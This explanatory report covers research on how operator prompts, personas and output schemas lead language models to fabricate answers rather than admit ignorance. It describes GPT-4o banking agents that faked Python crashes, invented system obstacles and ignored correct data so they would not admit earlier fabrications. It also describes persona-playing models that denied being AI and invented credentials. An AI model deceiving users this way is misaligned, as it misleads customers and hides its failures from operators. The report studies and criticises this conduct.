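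When models are ordered to answer questions they would otherwise decline, their answers are mostly wrong. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), a version of Qwen3-8B that had learned to abstain correctly answered 54% of the questions it chose to answer, but only 11% of those it first declined and then had to answer. GPT-5-mini's figures in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues were similar, at 43% and 9%.

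Pan and colleagues also asked whether wording affects a model's ability to pick out the questions it would get wrong. They define a *Refusal Index* as the rank correlation between a model's probability of abstaining on a question and its probability of answering it wrongly if forced to. An index of 1 means the model always abstains more readily on questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means its abstentions are unrelated to its errors. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.52 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.12.

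Five models' abstention rates varied widely across four prompts that encouraged different degrees of caution, with a standard deviation averaging 39% of the mean, compared with 9% for the index. The prompts mainly changed how readily a model abstained, and had little effect on how well it chose which questions to abstain on. If the same is true of an outright ban, the model's abstentions should be as well placed as before once an operator lifts the ban. A ban also discards more useful information from a model like Claude Sonnet 4 than from one whose abstentions are nearly random.

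Pressure can increase abstention as well as reduce it. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a confident earlier reply from the assistant lowered abstention by 32 percentage points in a Gemma model and 7 in gpt-oss when the retrieved evidence was neutral. An insistent user raised abstention in some models, by 41 points in gpt-oss and 21 in Qwen3.5. That user had asked the model to confirm a claim, and a model that can't confirm a claim may say so. A demand for a number doesn't allow that answer. The effect of the confident earlier reply is more worrying for an operator, because confident sample replies in a prompt might also lower abstention.

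Asking a model to be careful seems to work less reliably than ordering it to answer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), explicitly asking the model to use its confidence when deciding whether to abstain changed almost nothing. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested 20 paraphrases of an instruction that let Gemma 3 27B abstain. Even with the required confidence set at 100%, only 13 of them got the model to abstain more than 80% of the time.

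### What an instruction acts on inside the model

The evidence suggests that demanding an answer changes only what a model writes, not its ability to distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't. However, most of this evidence comes from small open models, and none comes from an operator's actual ban on hedging.

In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) gave seven models maths problems from an existing test set, ReliableMath. Most of its problems are unsolvable because they lack a necessary fact or contain a contradiction. The researchers used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. One probe predicted whether the problem was solvable, and the other predicted whether the model's reply would treat it as solvable. The researchers then added hints that a problem might have no solution.

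The hints mainly affected the second probe, which predicts the reply. In Gemma 4 31B, a strong hint reversed the prediction about the reply alone in 55% of cases, and the prediction about the problem alone in 8%. The other models showed the same pattern, although the difference for Llama 3.1 8B was not significant under a milder hint. These hints encouraged abstention, so the experiment doesn't show that a ban on abstaining works the same way in reverse. The solvability probe was less accurate than the reply probe in every model, so it is a rough measure of the model's information about solvability.

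If a model can represent that a question has no answer and still answer it, something else must determine whether it answers. Anthropic traced one such mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. The model declined questions about people by default, but internal features that respond to familiar names suppressed that default. When the researchers artificially activated those features for an invented name, the model stopped declining and made up facts about the person. This suggests that fabrications can arise without any instruction when a name seems familiar enough to switch off the default but the model doesn't know the fact the user wants.

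Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that settle this choice for unanswerable questions more generally. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions. Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score, called a *logit*. The researchers took the highest logit among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that begin an abstention:

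$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}.$$

If $\Delta$ is positive, the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a $\Delta$ of 3.25, so the leading answer token was $e^{3.25}$, or about 26, times as probable as the leading abstention token. The sign of $\Delta$ correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain 97.6% of the time. $\Delta$ tended to be lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models did detect a difference, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

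Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components responsible by attaching an adjustable gate to each one and training the gates to raise $\Delta$ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then applied pressure to open all the gates and, separately, to close them all, and kept the components whose gates resisted. These were a median of 5.2% of all components. Those that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers. Those that favour abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the lead that answering already had.

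The researchers also turned these components up and down:

| Change | Answers to unanswerable questions | Abstentions on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 32% |
| Strengthen answering components | 42% | 21% |
| Strengthen abstaining components | 20% | 42% |

Strengthening the answering components makes the model give more of the answers it had needlessly withheld, but it also makes the model fabricate more. An operator would expect the same effects from a ban on abstention. Neither change improves the model's judgement about which questions it can answer.

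But this circuit does more than turn answering on and off. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the answering components altogether, the models answered more often. Those components also help to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and without them the distinction largely broke down. The study covers only questions that have no answer, either in the material or at all, so it doesn't address the common case in which an answer exists and the model gets it wrong.

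Lim and colleagues changed abstention more directly. For each of three kinds of unanswerable question (missing evidence, unsolvable maths and false premises), they took the models' average internal activity and subtracted the average on answerable questions. They then extracted the component that the three differences shared. This component is a *direction*, a fixed pattern that a researcher can add to or subtract from a model's activity while it writes.

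Adding the direction to three models made them abstain on 78% to 100% of the answerable questions they had previously attempted. It also made them abstain on 88% to 93% of questions from a trivia set that the researchers hadn't used to find the direction. Subtracting it on unanswerable questions where the models had correctly abstained reduced abstention from 100% to between 1% and 41%, depending on the model and the question set. Subtracting a random pattern of the same size reduced abstention less, to between 56% and 95%.

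The direction controls whether a model withholds an answer, but not whether it has good reason to. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, the altered Llama model replied that there was no record of any such person, although the answer is Cleopatra. The random comparison is also weak because it used only one random pattern per model. Subtracting the direction also weakened safety refusals, so a developer who edits a model's activity to reduce abstention needs to retest its safety.

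Operators who use a provider's model can normally only write text, not make such edits. None of these experiments shows that the instruction "always give a definite answer" acts through the same components. It's reasonable to guess that it does, since the instruction is part of the input from which the model computes its logits, and a modest shift in $\Delta$ would change the outcome when the two options are close. Someone could test this by measuring $\Delta$ on the same questions with and without the instruction.

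### What providers let operators demand

Providers' rules treat the four kinds of wording differently. Anthropic allows instructions that have a plausible business reason, which would include a phrase ban or a length limit. By the same reasoning, "Never say you don't know" is acceptable as long as Claude can still hedge or refer the customer to the service desk. It is unacceptable when it leaves Claude only false or overconfident replies, because operators may not have Claude deceive users.

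OpenAI ranks some of its own rules above a developer's, so how far a developer can stop a model from admitting ignorance depends on the rank of the rule that calls for the admission. A retailer may reasonably ask for a brisk tone under either company's rules, but it has a much weaker case for demanding that the model say "yes" when asked whether a warranty covers a door seal its text doesn't mention.

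When De and Pavuluri demanded a pain score, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were among the models that seldom fabricated with confidence, which is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic ask for. But a provider can only rank or reject an instruction that visibly conflicts with honesty, and "answer in a few words" doesn't. That instruction still made most of the models in Phare worse at rejecting false claims, so operators can't rely on the provider's rules to catch the problem and have to test their own prompts with and without the length limit.

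## Personas that may not admit limits

A role like Ava, the retailer's all-knowing warranty expert, may lead the model to express more confidence than its accuracy justifies. If the operator also tells the model never to leave the role, it can't give some truthful replies, such as admitting that it is an AI. The evidence that roles inflate confidence is mixed. The evidence that forbidding a model to leave its role leads it to fabricate is more striking, but it comes mainly from one study of an old model.

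### Expert roles, confidence and accuracy

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o multiple-choice science questions in batches of ten. Each model answered as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and separately estimated how many of the ten questions that person would get right. The researchers then calculated how much more each model overrated the persona than it overrated itself:

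$$(\text{estimate}_{\text{persona}} - \text{score}_{\text{persona}}) - (\text{estimate}_{\text{self}} - \text{score}_{\text{self}}).$$

For instance, if a model scores 6 with or without the role, but estimates 9 for the expert and 7 for itself, the result is $(9-6)-(7-6)=2$. All three models had clearly positive results for experts and negative ones for laymen, although their accuracy was about the same in every role.

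This is weaker evidence about Ava than it looks. The researchers got the answers by telling the model "You are a" followed by the role, but they got the estimates by describing "A", an expert in the subject, and asking how many questions A could answer. A real physicist might well beat these models at physics, so a high estimate is a sensible reply. In a companion experiment, the models played people of different races, genders and ages and estimated their own scores in the role. Accuracy again barely changed, but Llama and Claude were underconfident in every role, while GPT-4o's estimates were more balanced. So a role can change a model's stated confidence with little effect on its accuracy, but it may lower that confidence rather than raise it.

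In *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) prompted five models to adopt different personalities, rate how relevant passages were to search queries, and state their confidence in each rating. The high-extraversion personality, described in its prompt as speaking "with enthusiasm and confidence", was the most like a lively brand voice, and it clearly worsened overconfidence only in Llama-3-70B. A meticulous, reliable personality made several models more confident when they were right, but did less well at limiting their confidence when they were wrong. A casual, disorganised personality reduced confidence in wrong ratings in all 24 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, and an anxious one did so in every model except DeepSeek-v3.

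A model could make these improvements by lowering its confidence in every rating, without getting better at spotting its own mistakes. Chen and colleagues measured overall reliability as the harmonic mean of the average confidence in correct ratings and one minus the average confidence in wrong ones. A model that always reports 90% gets 0.9 and 0.1, with a harmonic mean of 0.18. If it always reports 60%, it gets 0.6 and 0.4, and the mean rises to 0.48, although its confidence still doesn't help distinguish correct ratings from wrong ones.

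A model's stated confidence may change with almost any change in tone. According to *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), adding approval, criticism or even irrelevant remarks to a prompt raised the model's stated confidence and made it less closely related to the model's internal probabilities. An operator therefore can't predict from a persona's description whether it will make the model sound too sure.

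The evidence that expert personas improve answers is poor, though many operators choose them for that reason. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023) tested 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions and found no improvement over having no persona. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 sets of questions. Expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference, but one model, playing a narrow specialist, did worse on 22% of the sets and better on half as many. Irrelevant details did more damage. In the worst cases, adding a name or a favourite colour cut accuracy by almost 30 percentage points, so even an assistant's name is worth testing.

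In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found a more consistent loss. Accuracy on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and to 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral-7B correctly worked out the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when playing a maths expert. They suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode, which interferes with recalling facts.

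Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, looked for fabrication in longer replies from eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They took tasks that real users had set with a role attached and ran each with and without the role. A language model then checked the replies for specifics, such as statistics or citations, that nothing in the conversation supported. The role changed each model's score by less than three percentage points. Six of the eight did worse with it, but replies written in a role were longer, and the effect disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length. An expert role on its own therefore seems to add little fabrication beyond what comes from writing more, though the researchers did not check whether the unsupported specifics were false.

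### Roles that conflict with the truth about the model

A model playing a persona is more likely to fabricate answers when the user asks about something the role itself misrepresents. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked 16 open models four questions about their expertise, including how they had acquired their knowledge. Without a persona, the models acknowledged being an AI in 99.8% of replies. When they played a neurosurgeon, a financial advisor, a small business owner or a classical musician, they did so in only 36.2%. One model playing the neurosurgeon described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations.

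On the first question, the financial advisor persona acknowledged being an AI in 35.4% of replies, compared with 3.8% for the neurosurgeon. This difference may come more from the invented biographies than from the professions, because the neurosurgeon prompt described 25 years' experience at top medical centres, while the financial advisor prompt mentioned only having helped hundreds of clients.

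Diep then tried adding different instructions to the neurosurgeon prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Replies acknowledging AI |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| "You are roleplaying as" instead of "You are" | 12.4% |
| "Always prioritize honesty" | 26.2% |
| "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" | 66.6% |

The models kept the role under all four prompts, so the role didn't prevent them from telling the truth. A general appeal to honesty did little, perhaps because it leaves unclear what honesty requires of a fictional surgeon. The specific permission raised the rate by more than ten points in 12 of the 16 models, but its effect ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of almost 90. These questions were about what the model is, and no one has shown that the same kind of sentence works as well when the model doesn't know a fact about the world.

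A persona can also require a model to falsely claim ignorance. *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces an example from a behaviour rule in which an operator tells a bot called Fred to plead ignorance or deflect if users ask whether it runs on GPT-4. The approved reply is "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." An operator may have a fair commercial reason to keep its supplier secret, but "I can't discuss that" would keep the secret without a false claim of ignorance.

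### Banking agents with fewer and fewer honest replies

*Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, J.P. Morgan AI Research, 2026) examines how agents behave when their rules conflict. The work began after a strange test of a banking agent running on GPT-4o. A user demanded billing details without entering a one-time password, and the agent resisted several tricks. When the user wrote that the connection would "die" unless the agent gave the information, the agent's next three replies were Python error messages. It went back to normal once the user offered to enter the password.

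The researchers say that the system contained no such errors and that the model had faked a crash. Outsiders can't check this, because the bank hasn't released the code or data. A content filter blocked some of the team's experimental prompts as jailbreak attempts, and a blocked request might produce a genuine error like these. But each message contains a memory address with a "w" in it, and a real address has only digits and the letters a to f after the opening "0x". The controlled experiments are better evidence, and the agents never faked a full crash in them.

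In those experiments, GPT-4o played staff in five divisions of a retail bank. The billing agent, for example, had to help with billing questions but could not open the billing records, because the researchers had removed that step from its permitted actions. A second language model played an increasingly frustrated customer. Pattern-matching rules and language-model classifiers flagged replies that blamed an invented obstacle.

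The researchers increased the pressure over nine levels:

| Level | Addition | Reply it was meant to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Basic rules only | – |
| 1 | Threat of decommissioning | – |
| 2 | Permission to give plausible explanations | – |
| 3 | Hints at inventing obstacles | – |
| 4 | Countdown and alerts about rule violations | Giving out the data |
| 5 | Billing data removed, breaks in character detected | "I'm just an AI" |
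| 6 | Agent told it doesn't know the bank's policies | Citing a policy |
| 7 | Ban on retracting claims, sample error fragments | Admitting an earlier mistake |
| 8 | Customer produces evidence against the agent's story | – |

At levels 0 to 3, the agents fabricated no obstacles in 360 turns. They suggested another department, gave out data from their prompts (62 times) or dropped the persona (26 times). Some of these replies broke the bank's rules, but they were truthful. The count is also zero for the 60 turns at level 4, although the paper mentions an agent at this level citing "audit restrictions" that its prompt didn't contain. The count therefore depends on what qualifies as a fabricated obstacle.

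Fabrication was clear at level 5, with 22 fabricated replies in 300 turns. One agent knew only that the customer's records were loading. By turn 12 it had blamed an "audit restriction", and by turn 19 a slow hand-off between the main records system and a billing module, none of which appeared in its prompt. There were 4 fabricated replies in 30 turns at level 6 and 100 in 300 at level 7. At level 8, a simulated journalist claimed to have checked the bank's status page, and the agent replaced its technical excuses with one vaguer story that was also unfounded.

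These totals include eight long sessions of 60 turns each, four at level 5 and four at level 7. In half of them the customer was a retired man or woman who extracted promises and then held the agent to them, and in the other half a software engineer who asked for technical details. The agent fabricated replies in six of the eight sessions, with counts of 8, 1, 5 and 0 at level 5 and 30, 23, 18 and 0 at level 7. (The paper gives 17.75 as the level 7 average for sessions with any fabrication, but that is the average for all four sessions. The correct figure is 23.7.) Both sessions without fabrication involved the engineer, but so did two sessions with it, so small differences early in a conversation may decide whether an agent starts to fabricate.

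Rodríguez and colleagues also tested whether the truth would stop an agent that had started. They put the customer's correct balance and next payment into the agent's input partway through six conversations:

| Level | Data added at turn | Fabricated replies before | Agent's use of the data | Fabricated replies after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | Gave the figures | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | Acknowledged them, still blamed the system | 2 |
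| 5 | 15 | 3 | Ignored them | 5 |
| 5 | 20 | 6 | Ignored them | 8 |
| 7 | 10 | 2 | Ignored them | 12 |
| 7 | 15 | 5 | Ignored them | 14 |

The researchers interpret this as a "point of no return", after which using the data would mean admitting to earlier fabrications. That's plausible, but each row is a single conversation, and the agents that had fabricated more had also been under pressure for longer. An agent that ignored the figures it was given may also have still been obeying the ban on disclosing billing data, although this wouldn't explain why it kept inventing reasons.

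### How far the banking results carry over

The biggest problem is that the agents were given hints about inventing obstacles. Each level adds to the one before, so the agents at level 5 presumably still had these hints, along with permission to give plausible explanations. Level 3 produced no fabrication, so the hints and permission weren't enough on their own. But nobody ran level 5 without them, so we don't know whether removing honest replies is enough on its own either. Level 7 also showed the agent broken error messages. One agent completed "ERROR 50..." as "ERROR 502: Gateway Timeout" and explained the timeout to the customer. This shows that GPT-4o will elaborate on an excuse it has been given, which is less surprising than inventing one.

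The researchers attribute fabrication to rules that no honest reply can satisfy, but they also say that only level 7 rules out every honest reply. At level 5, the agent could have said, "Your records are still loading, and I don't know why," which is true, in character and reveals no secret rule. Even at level 7, one agent got through 60 turns without fabricating. So the conflict seems to make fabrication more likely without forcing it. An agent may fabricate while an honest reply is still available, and an operator might prevent this with a prompt that points to that reply.

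The results also come from one model, released in May 2024. The newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted De and Pavuluri's demands for a pain score fairly well, but no one has tested them in these banking conversations. In the eight long sessions, the model began fabricating between turns 11 and 32, by which time many real customers would have left.

Some of the conditions are nevertheless ordinary. Operators often tell an assistant to stay in character, keep its instructions secret and not reveal certain data. If the billing system then fails, the assistant has to explain a problem it knows nothing about, much like the agent at level 5. Rodríguez and colleagues add that common software for building agents passes raw error messages into the model's input, so the model in a real product may also receive fragments like those at level 7.

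Threats of decommissioning, hints about inventing obstacles and a ban on retracting false claims are not normal persona rules. But a retailer could accidentally come close to level 2 with an instruction such as "Always give the customer a reason for the delay", because the model may not have a reason to give. Many support assistants can pass a customer to a person, which gives them an honest alternative to making up an answer. A rule against handing customers over makes an ordinary persona more like the ones in the study.

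### A persona that can admit ignorance

There are still good reasons to use personas. A persona keeps the assistant's tone consistent across conversations and makes it recognisable as the shop's own. It can also improve the content of answers. Hu and colleagues found that expert personas improved writing, information extraction and answer structure, and that a "safety monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests that models refused on one test from 53.2% to 70.9%. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared 38 expert roles on 1,140 questions and found small differences overall, with the best results in advisory fields such as medicine and psychology.

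In one example from Ji and colleagues, a model gave a generic reply to a request for software that detects sepsis. When "as a data scientist" was added to the request, the reply included a warning that the usual treatment with fluids can be dangerous after a brain injury.

An operator can keep most of these benefits by describing how the persona speaks and what it helps with, without claiming that it knows everything. The retailer might write:

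> You are Ava, the shop's AI warranty assistant. You are warm, brief and practical. You know only what the warranty text says. If it doesn't answer a question, say so and offer the service desk. If a system fails and you don't know why, say that you don't know why.

Ava could then reply to the question about the cracked door seal, "Sorry about your door! The warranty text I have doesn't mention seals, so I can't tell you whether yours is covered. The service desk can check for you." This reply fits Ava's persona and role, and it tells the customer where to get an answer.

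A formal voice may make such replies easier. Rodríguez and colleagues report that, of their five roles, only the compliance officer didn't fabricate at level 5, because it could say things like "I am not authorised to comment" while staying in role. But their appendix includes an excuse invented by a compliance officer at that same level, so the evidence is only suggestive. The phrase is also honest only if lack of authorisation is the real reason for not answering.

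The retailer should test the honesty instructions with the full persona switched on. In the experiment by Ji and colleagues, adding a role reduced how often all eight models followed explicit instructions, by 17 to 30 percentage points. Those instructions concerned things like length, required words and format, so the effect on "say so if you don't know" could be smaller. Still, an instruction that works for a plain assistant may not work for Ava. Diep's results for the financial advisor and the neurosurgeon suggest that even an instruction that works for Ava may fail with the shop's next persona.

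## Answer formats with no place for "unknown"

Many of a model's replies go to software instead of a person. The retailer might have a model read the transcript of each support call and fill in a record for a dashboard to count. Telling the model to admit ignorance may not help here, because the record may have no place for "unknown".

### A schema for support tickets

Such records usually use JSON, a plain-text notation that pairs field names with values. A *JSON Schema* lists the fields a record must have and the values each one may take. The retailer's might look like this:

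```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "customer_sentiment": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["positive", "neutral", "negative"]
    },
    "main_complaints": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {"type": "string"},
      "minItems": 1
    },
    "representative_quote": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["customer_sentiment", "main_complaints", "representative_quote"],
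  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `enum` keyword limits the sentiment to one of those three words. `minItems` requires at least one complaint, and `required` means the record must contain all three fields.

Suppose the recording failed, and the ticket shows only the length of the call and its priority. A model answering in prose could write that there is no transcript. In this schema, it could still write "no quote available" in the last field, which takes any text, but each of the three permitted sentiments is a claim about a customer whose words the model never received.

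The operator can put the schema in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it, or enforce it with *constrained decoding*. As *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains, before the model generates each token, a program checks which tokens could continue a valid record and sets the probability of all the others to zero.

Suppose the model has written the field name `customer_sentiment` and is about to write the value. With invented probabilities, and treating each word as one token, the step looks like this:

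| Next word | Model's probability | Allowed by the schema? | Probability after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | 90% | no | 0% |
| negative | 6% | yes | 60% |
| neutral | 3% | yes | 30% |
| positive | 1% | yes | 10% |

The model gave "unknown" a 90% probability, but the program doesn't allow that answer. The allowed words share the remaining 10%, so the program divides each of their probabilities by 0.1 to make them add up to 100%. This raises "negative" from 6% to 60%, and the dashboard will probably count an unhappy customer. Anyone with access to the unfiltered probabilities can still see the 90% on "unknown".

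A schema can also cause a fabrication without filtering. If the prompt contains the schema, the model may pick one of the three words because "unknown" isn't listed as an option, even when nothing enforces the schema.

### The same question in three formats

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested how much the format matters. The main test used 40 invented social media posts that showed how many likes and replies each had received, but not what any reply said. Thirteen models had to describe how people were reacting, in one of three formats:

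- two to four sentences of prose
- JSON in which every field allowed an escape value ("insufficient_evidence" or null)
- JSON with required fields and no escape value

The schemas were included in the prompts but not enforced by constrained decoding. Code scored the JSON by checking for escape values, and a language model judged the prose. The table shows the share of replies that contained a fabrication.

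| Model | Prose | JSON with escape values | JSON without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

(Each figure for a single model comes from 40 trials, except that Opus had 53 in each JSON format.)

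GPT-5.5 fabricated once in 40 prose replies and in all 40 records without an escape value such as "unknown". In those records, for instance, it called the reaction "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. The 95% confidence intervals are 0–13% and 91–100%, so chance can't explain the difference.

The other models are weaker evidence that the format causes fabrication. Eight of the nine open models already fabricated in at least 82% of their prose replies, which left little room for required fields to raise the rate. Haiku fabricated less under the strictest format because it refused to fill in the form in all 40 trials and explained why in prose. Opus broke the format in 39 of its 53 trials. The large change from honesty to fabrication therefore appears in only one model, though an operator might well choose such a model after testing it in a chat window.

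Haiku and Opus could refuse in prose only because nothing enforced the schema. Usman enforced it with constrained decoding on five open models, which fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials without an escape value and in 100% with one. In the 200 records where an escape value was available, the models used it 12 times for the level of controversy and never for the sentiment, the themes or the quoted reaction. Usman did not run the Claude models this way, so we don't know what they would write if they couldn't break the format.

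Usman concludes that the open models noticed the escape value but chose not to use it where that would mean giving up an answer. A simpler explanation is that a post with 12,400 likes looks popular, but the number of likes is little evidence of how controversial it is. This also weakens the claim that the sentiment field was unanswerable, since "positive" may be a fair guess about a much-liked post. The likes could not justify inventing a theme or quotation, however.

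### Closed lists, free text and instructions

Usman also gave GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models 20 support tickets whose calls had no transcript. GPT-5.5 again fabricated in 0%, 0% and 100% of trials across the three formats. In the last format it invented a sentiment in all 20 records, complaints in 3 and a quotation in none, because it could write "no quote available" in the free-text field. (Usman's abstract describes GPT-5.5 as quoting customers it never heard, which this count contradicts.)

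The model had inferred from a high priority and three earlier contacts that one customer was "frustrated". That's a sensible guess, but the dashboard counts it the same as a judgement based on the customer's words. Suppose 100 of the retailer's 1,000 monthly calls have no transcript, and 270 of the other 900 are negative. If the model marks all 100 as negative, the reported share of negative calls rises from 30% to 37%, even though customers are no unhappier.

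None of the three Claude models fabricated anything about the tickets in any format, not even Sonnet, which had fabricated in 90% of the records about social media posts. An operator therefore can't assume that a model which is honest with one schema will be honest with another. When the tickets included transcripts, all four models filled in every field correctly, so their refusals weren't general caution. Opus refused in a particularly useful way, by returning valid JSON of its own design with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason, which an operator's code could recognise.

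A system instruction not to infer sentiment cut fabrication from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the prose task, but it didn't reliably help when the model had to fill in required fields. It made no difference to four of six models, including GPT-5.5, which still fabricated every time. Phi-4 went from 100% to 0% by filling every field with null, which the schema didn't permit. Opus rarely fabricated with or without the instruction. Each model had only ten trials, but an operator who has tested an honesty instruction on prose answers should test it again after switching to JSON.

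*PhantomFill* has a single author and covers only two kinds of invented input, all in English. Usman also accessed the GPT and Claude models through their makers' command-line tools, which may add their own instructions. The exact percentages may differ in other products, but GPT-5.5's result shows that doing well in prose doesn't guarantee that a model will fill in records honestly.

### Choosing a tool when none fits

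Models also fill in forms when they use *tools*, functions in the operator's software such as one that looks up an order. The model picks a tool from a closed list and supplies its *parameters*, the values the tool needs. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested how constrained decoding affects a model's ability to pick no tool.

Lee paired each of 200 requests with two lists of ten tools, only one of which contained a suitable tool. For the other list, the correct answer was "None", which the decoder always allowed. Three small Qwen3 models answered in English and Korean, first freely and then with the output restricted to the ten tool names and "None". The table shows how this constrained decoding changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

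| Model | Language | Correctly choosing "None" | Choosing the right tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Korean | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | English | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Korean | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | English | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | Korean | +1.5 | +62.7 |

Constrained decoding significantly reduced correct abstention in four of the six cases and increased it in none, but accuracy over both kinds of request rose by 7.7 points on average. An operator who looked only at overall accuracy would keep the constraint and might not notice that the assistant makes more tool calls it shouldn't.

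Constrained decoding limits the model to a closed list of words and also stops it after one line. Lee separated these effects by adding a condition that only stopped the model after the first line. For the smallest model, tested in Korean, stopping early lowered correct abstention by 20 points, and the closed list restored 19.5 of them. Across all six cases, the closed list turned 698 wrong replies into correct abstentions, but 545 of those replies had contained no readable answer. The list therefore mostly replaced unusable text, which is valuable but doesn't mean the model became better at judging when to abstain.

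These models are much smaller than most commercial ones, and Lee used a single software setup. Larger models make similar mistakes without constrained decoding, though less often. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) measured how often models chose correctly between acting and holding back when a request might lack a needed value. GPT-5.4 scored 82% and the small gemma-4-E4B 70%. When the missing item was a tool, they scored 80% and 66%.

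Anthropic's *Define tools* warns that Haiku models "may infer missing parameters", and recommends the larger Claude Opus 4.8 for ambiguous queries because it asks for clarification when needed. An operator who forces a tool call prevents the model from asking first, because it can't write any text before the call. Claude Mythos Preview doesn't accept forced tool calls.

### Placeholders that look like data

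Sometimes the operator's own instructions specify the false value. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Bench*, an Apple test of how well models turn images into JSON, told models what to enter when an image doesn't supply a required value. If the schema has no default of its own, the rules are:

| Type of field | Value to enter |
|---|---|
| Closed list | the first value listed |
| Text | # |
| Number | 0 |
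| True or false | false |
| Date | 1970-01-01 |

The same prompt says "Never hallucinate values." A "#" is obviously a placeholder, and most people would be suspicious of a support call from 1970. But under these rules, a model filling in the retailer's schema would record every customer without a transcript as "positive", because that word comes first. With a true-or-false field for warranty cover, it would tell the owner of the cracked door seal that the warranty doesn't cover it. Both answers would be fabricated, even though the model had followed its instructions.

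Fixed placeholders are at least more predictable than free guesses. The retailer could filter out "positive" if it appeared only as a placeholder, but it is also the correct value for happy customers. Feng and colleagues used the same rules to create the benchmark's answers, so a model scores points for entering the placeholder. They used almost the same process to produce 114,000 training examples, which could teach a model to enter placeholders habitually.

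### What model providers warn about

OpenAI warns in its *Structured Outputs* guide that a model's efforts to follow a schema "can result in hallucinations if the input is completely unrelated to the schema". That warning is too narrow, because a model can also invent details when the input is related but incomplete, such as a support ticket without a transcript. OpenAI suggests instructing the model to return empty values or a set sentence when the input doesn't suit the task. In *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes GPT-5.2 inventing invoice details from empty input despite a similar instruction. The developer couldn't reproduce this when calling the model directly, so it's only an anecdote.

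OpenAI's format also has a separate field for refusals, but it's meant for safety refusals, not for cases where the model lacks evidence.

Google Cloud's *Structured output* guide explains that making a field required forces the model to provide a value, and that with too little context the model relies mainly on its training data. Google recommends letting fields be null to reduce hallucinations. In its example, a weather report doesn't mention Tuesday's wind, so the model enters null for that day's wind speed.

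The entry "Claude invents tool parameters" in Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* covers only parameters that aren't in the schema and values outside a closed list. Strict enforcement prevents both, but it can't stop a model from choosing a value that is on the list and false. The made-up moods on the retailer's dashboard are errors of this kind.

### What valid output is worth

Operators still have good reasons to enforce a schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists the problems this prevents, including broken JSON, missing fields and the retries they cause. When OpenAI launched its version in 2024, it reported in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* that a new GPT-4o model followed complex schemas 100% of the time, while an older GPT-4 model did so less than 40% of the time. OpenAI had also trained the new model to understand schemas better, so enforcement alone doesn't explain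 the gap. A program that expects JSON would treat Haiku's honest refusals in prose as failures.

Enforcing a schema may slightly reduce accuracy even when the information is available. Feng and colleagues compared the providers' structured output features with plain requests to follow the schema on about 1,200 of their images. With enforcement, the share of correct field values fell by 1.7 to 5.1 percentage points across all six models. Only the two GPT-4o models produced valid records more often with enforcement. The other four already followed the schema at least 98% of the time when simply asked, and did worse with enforcement.

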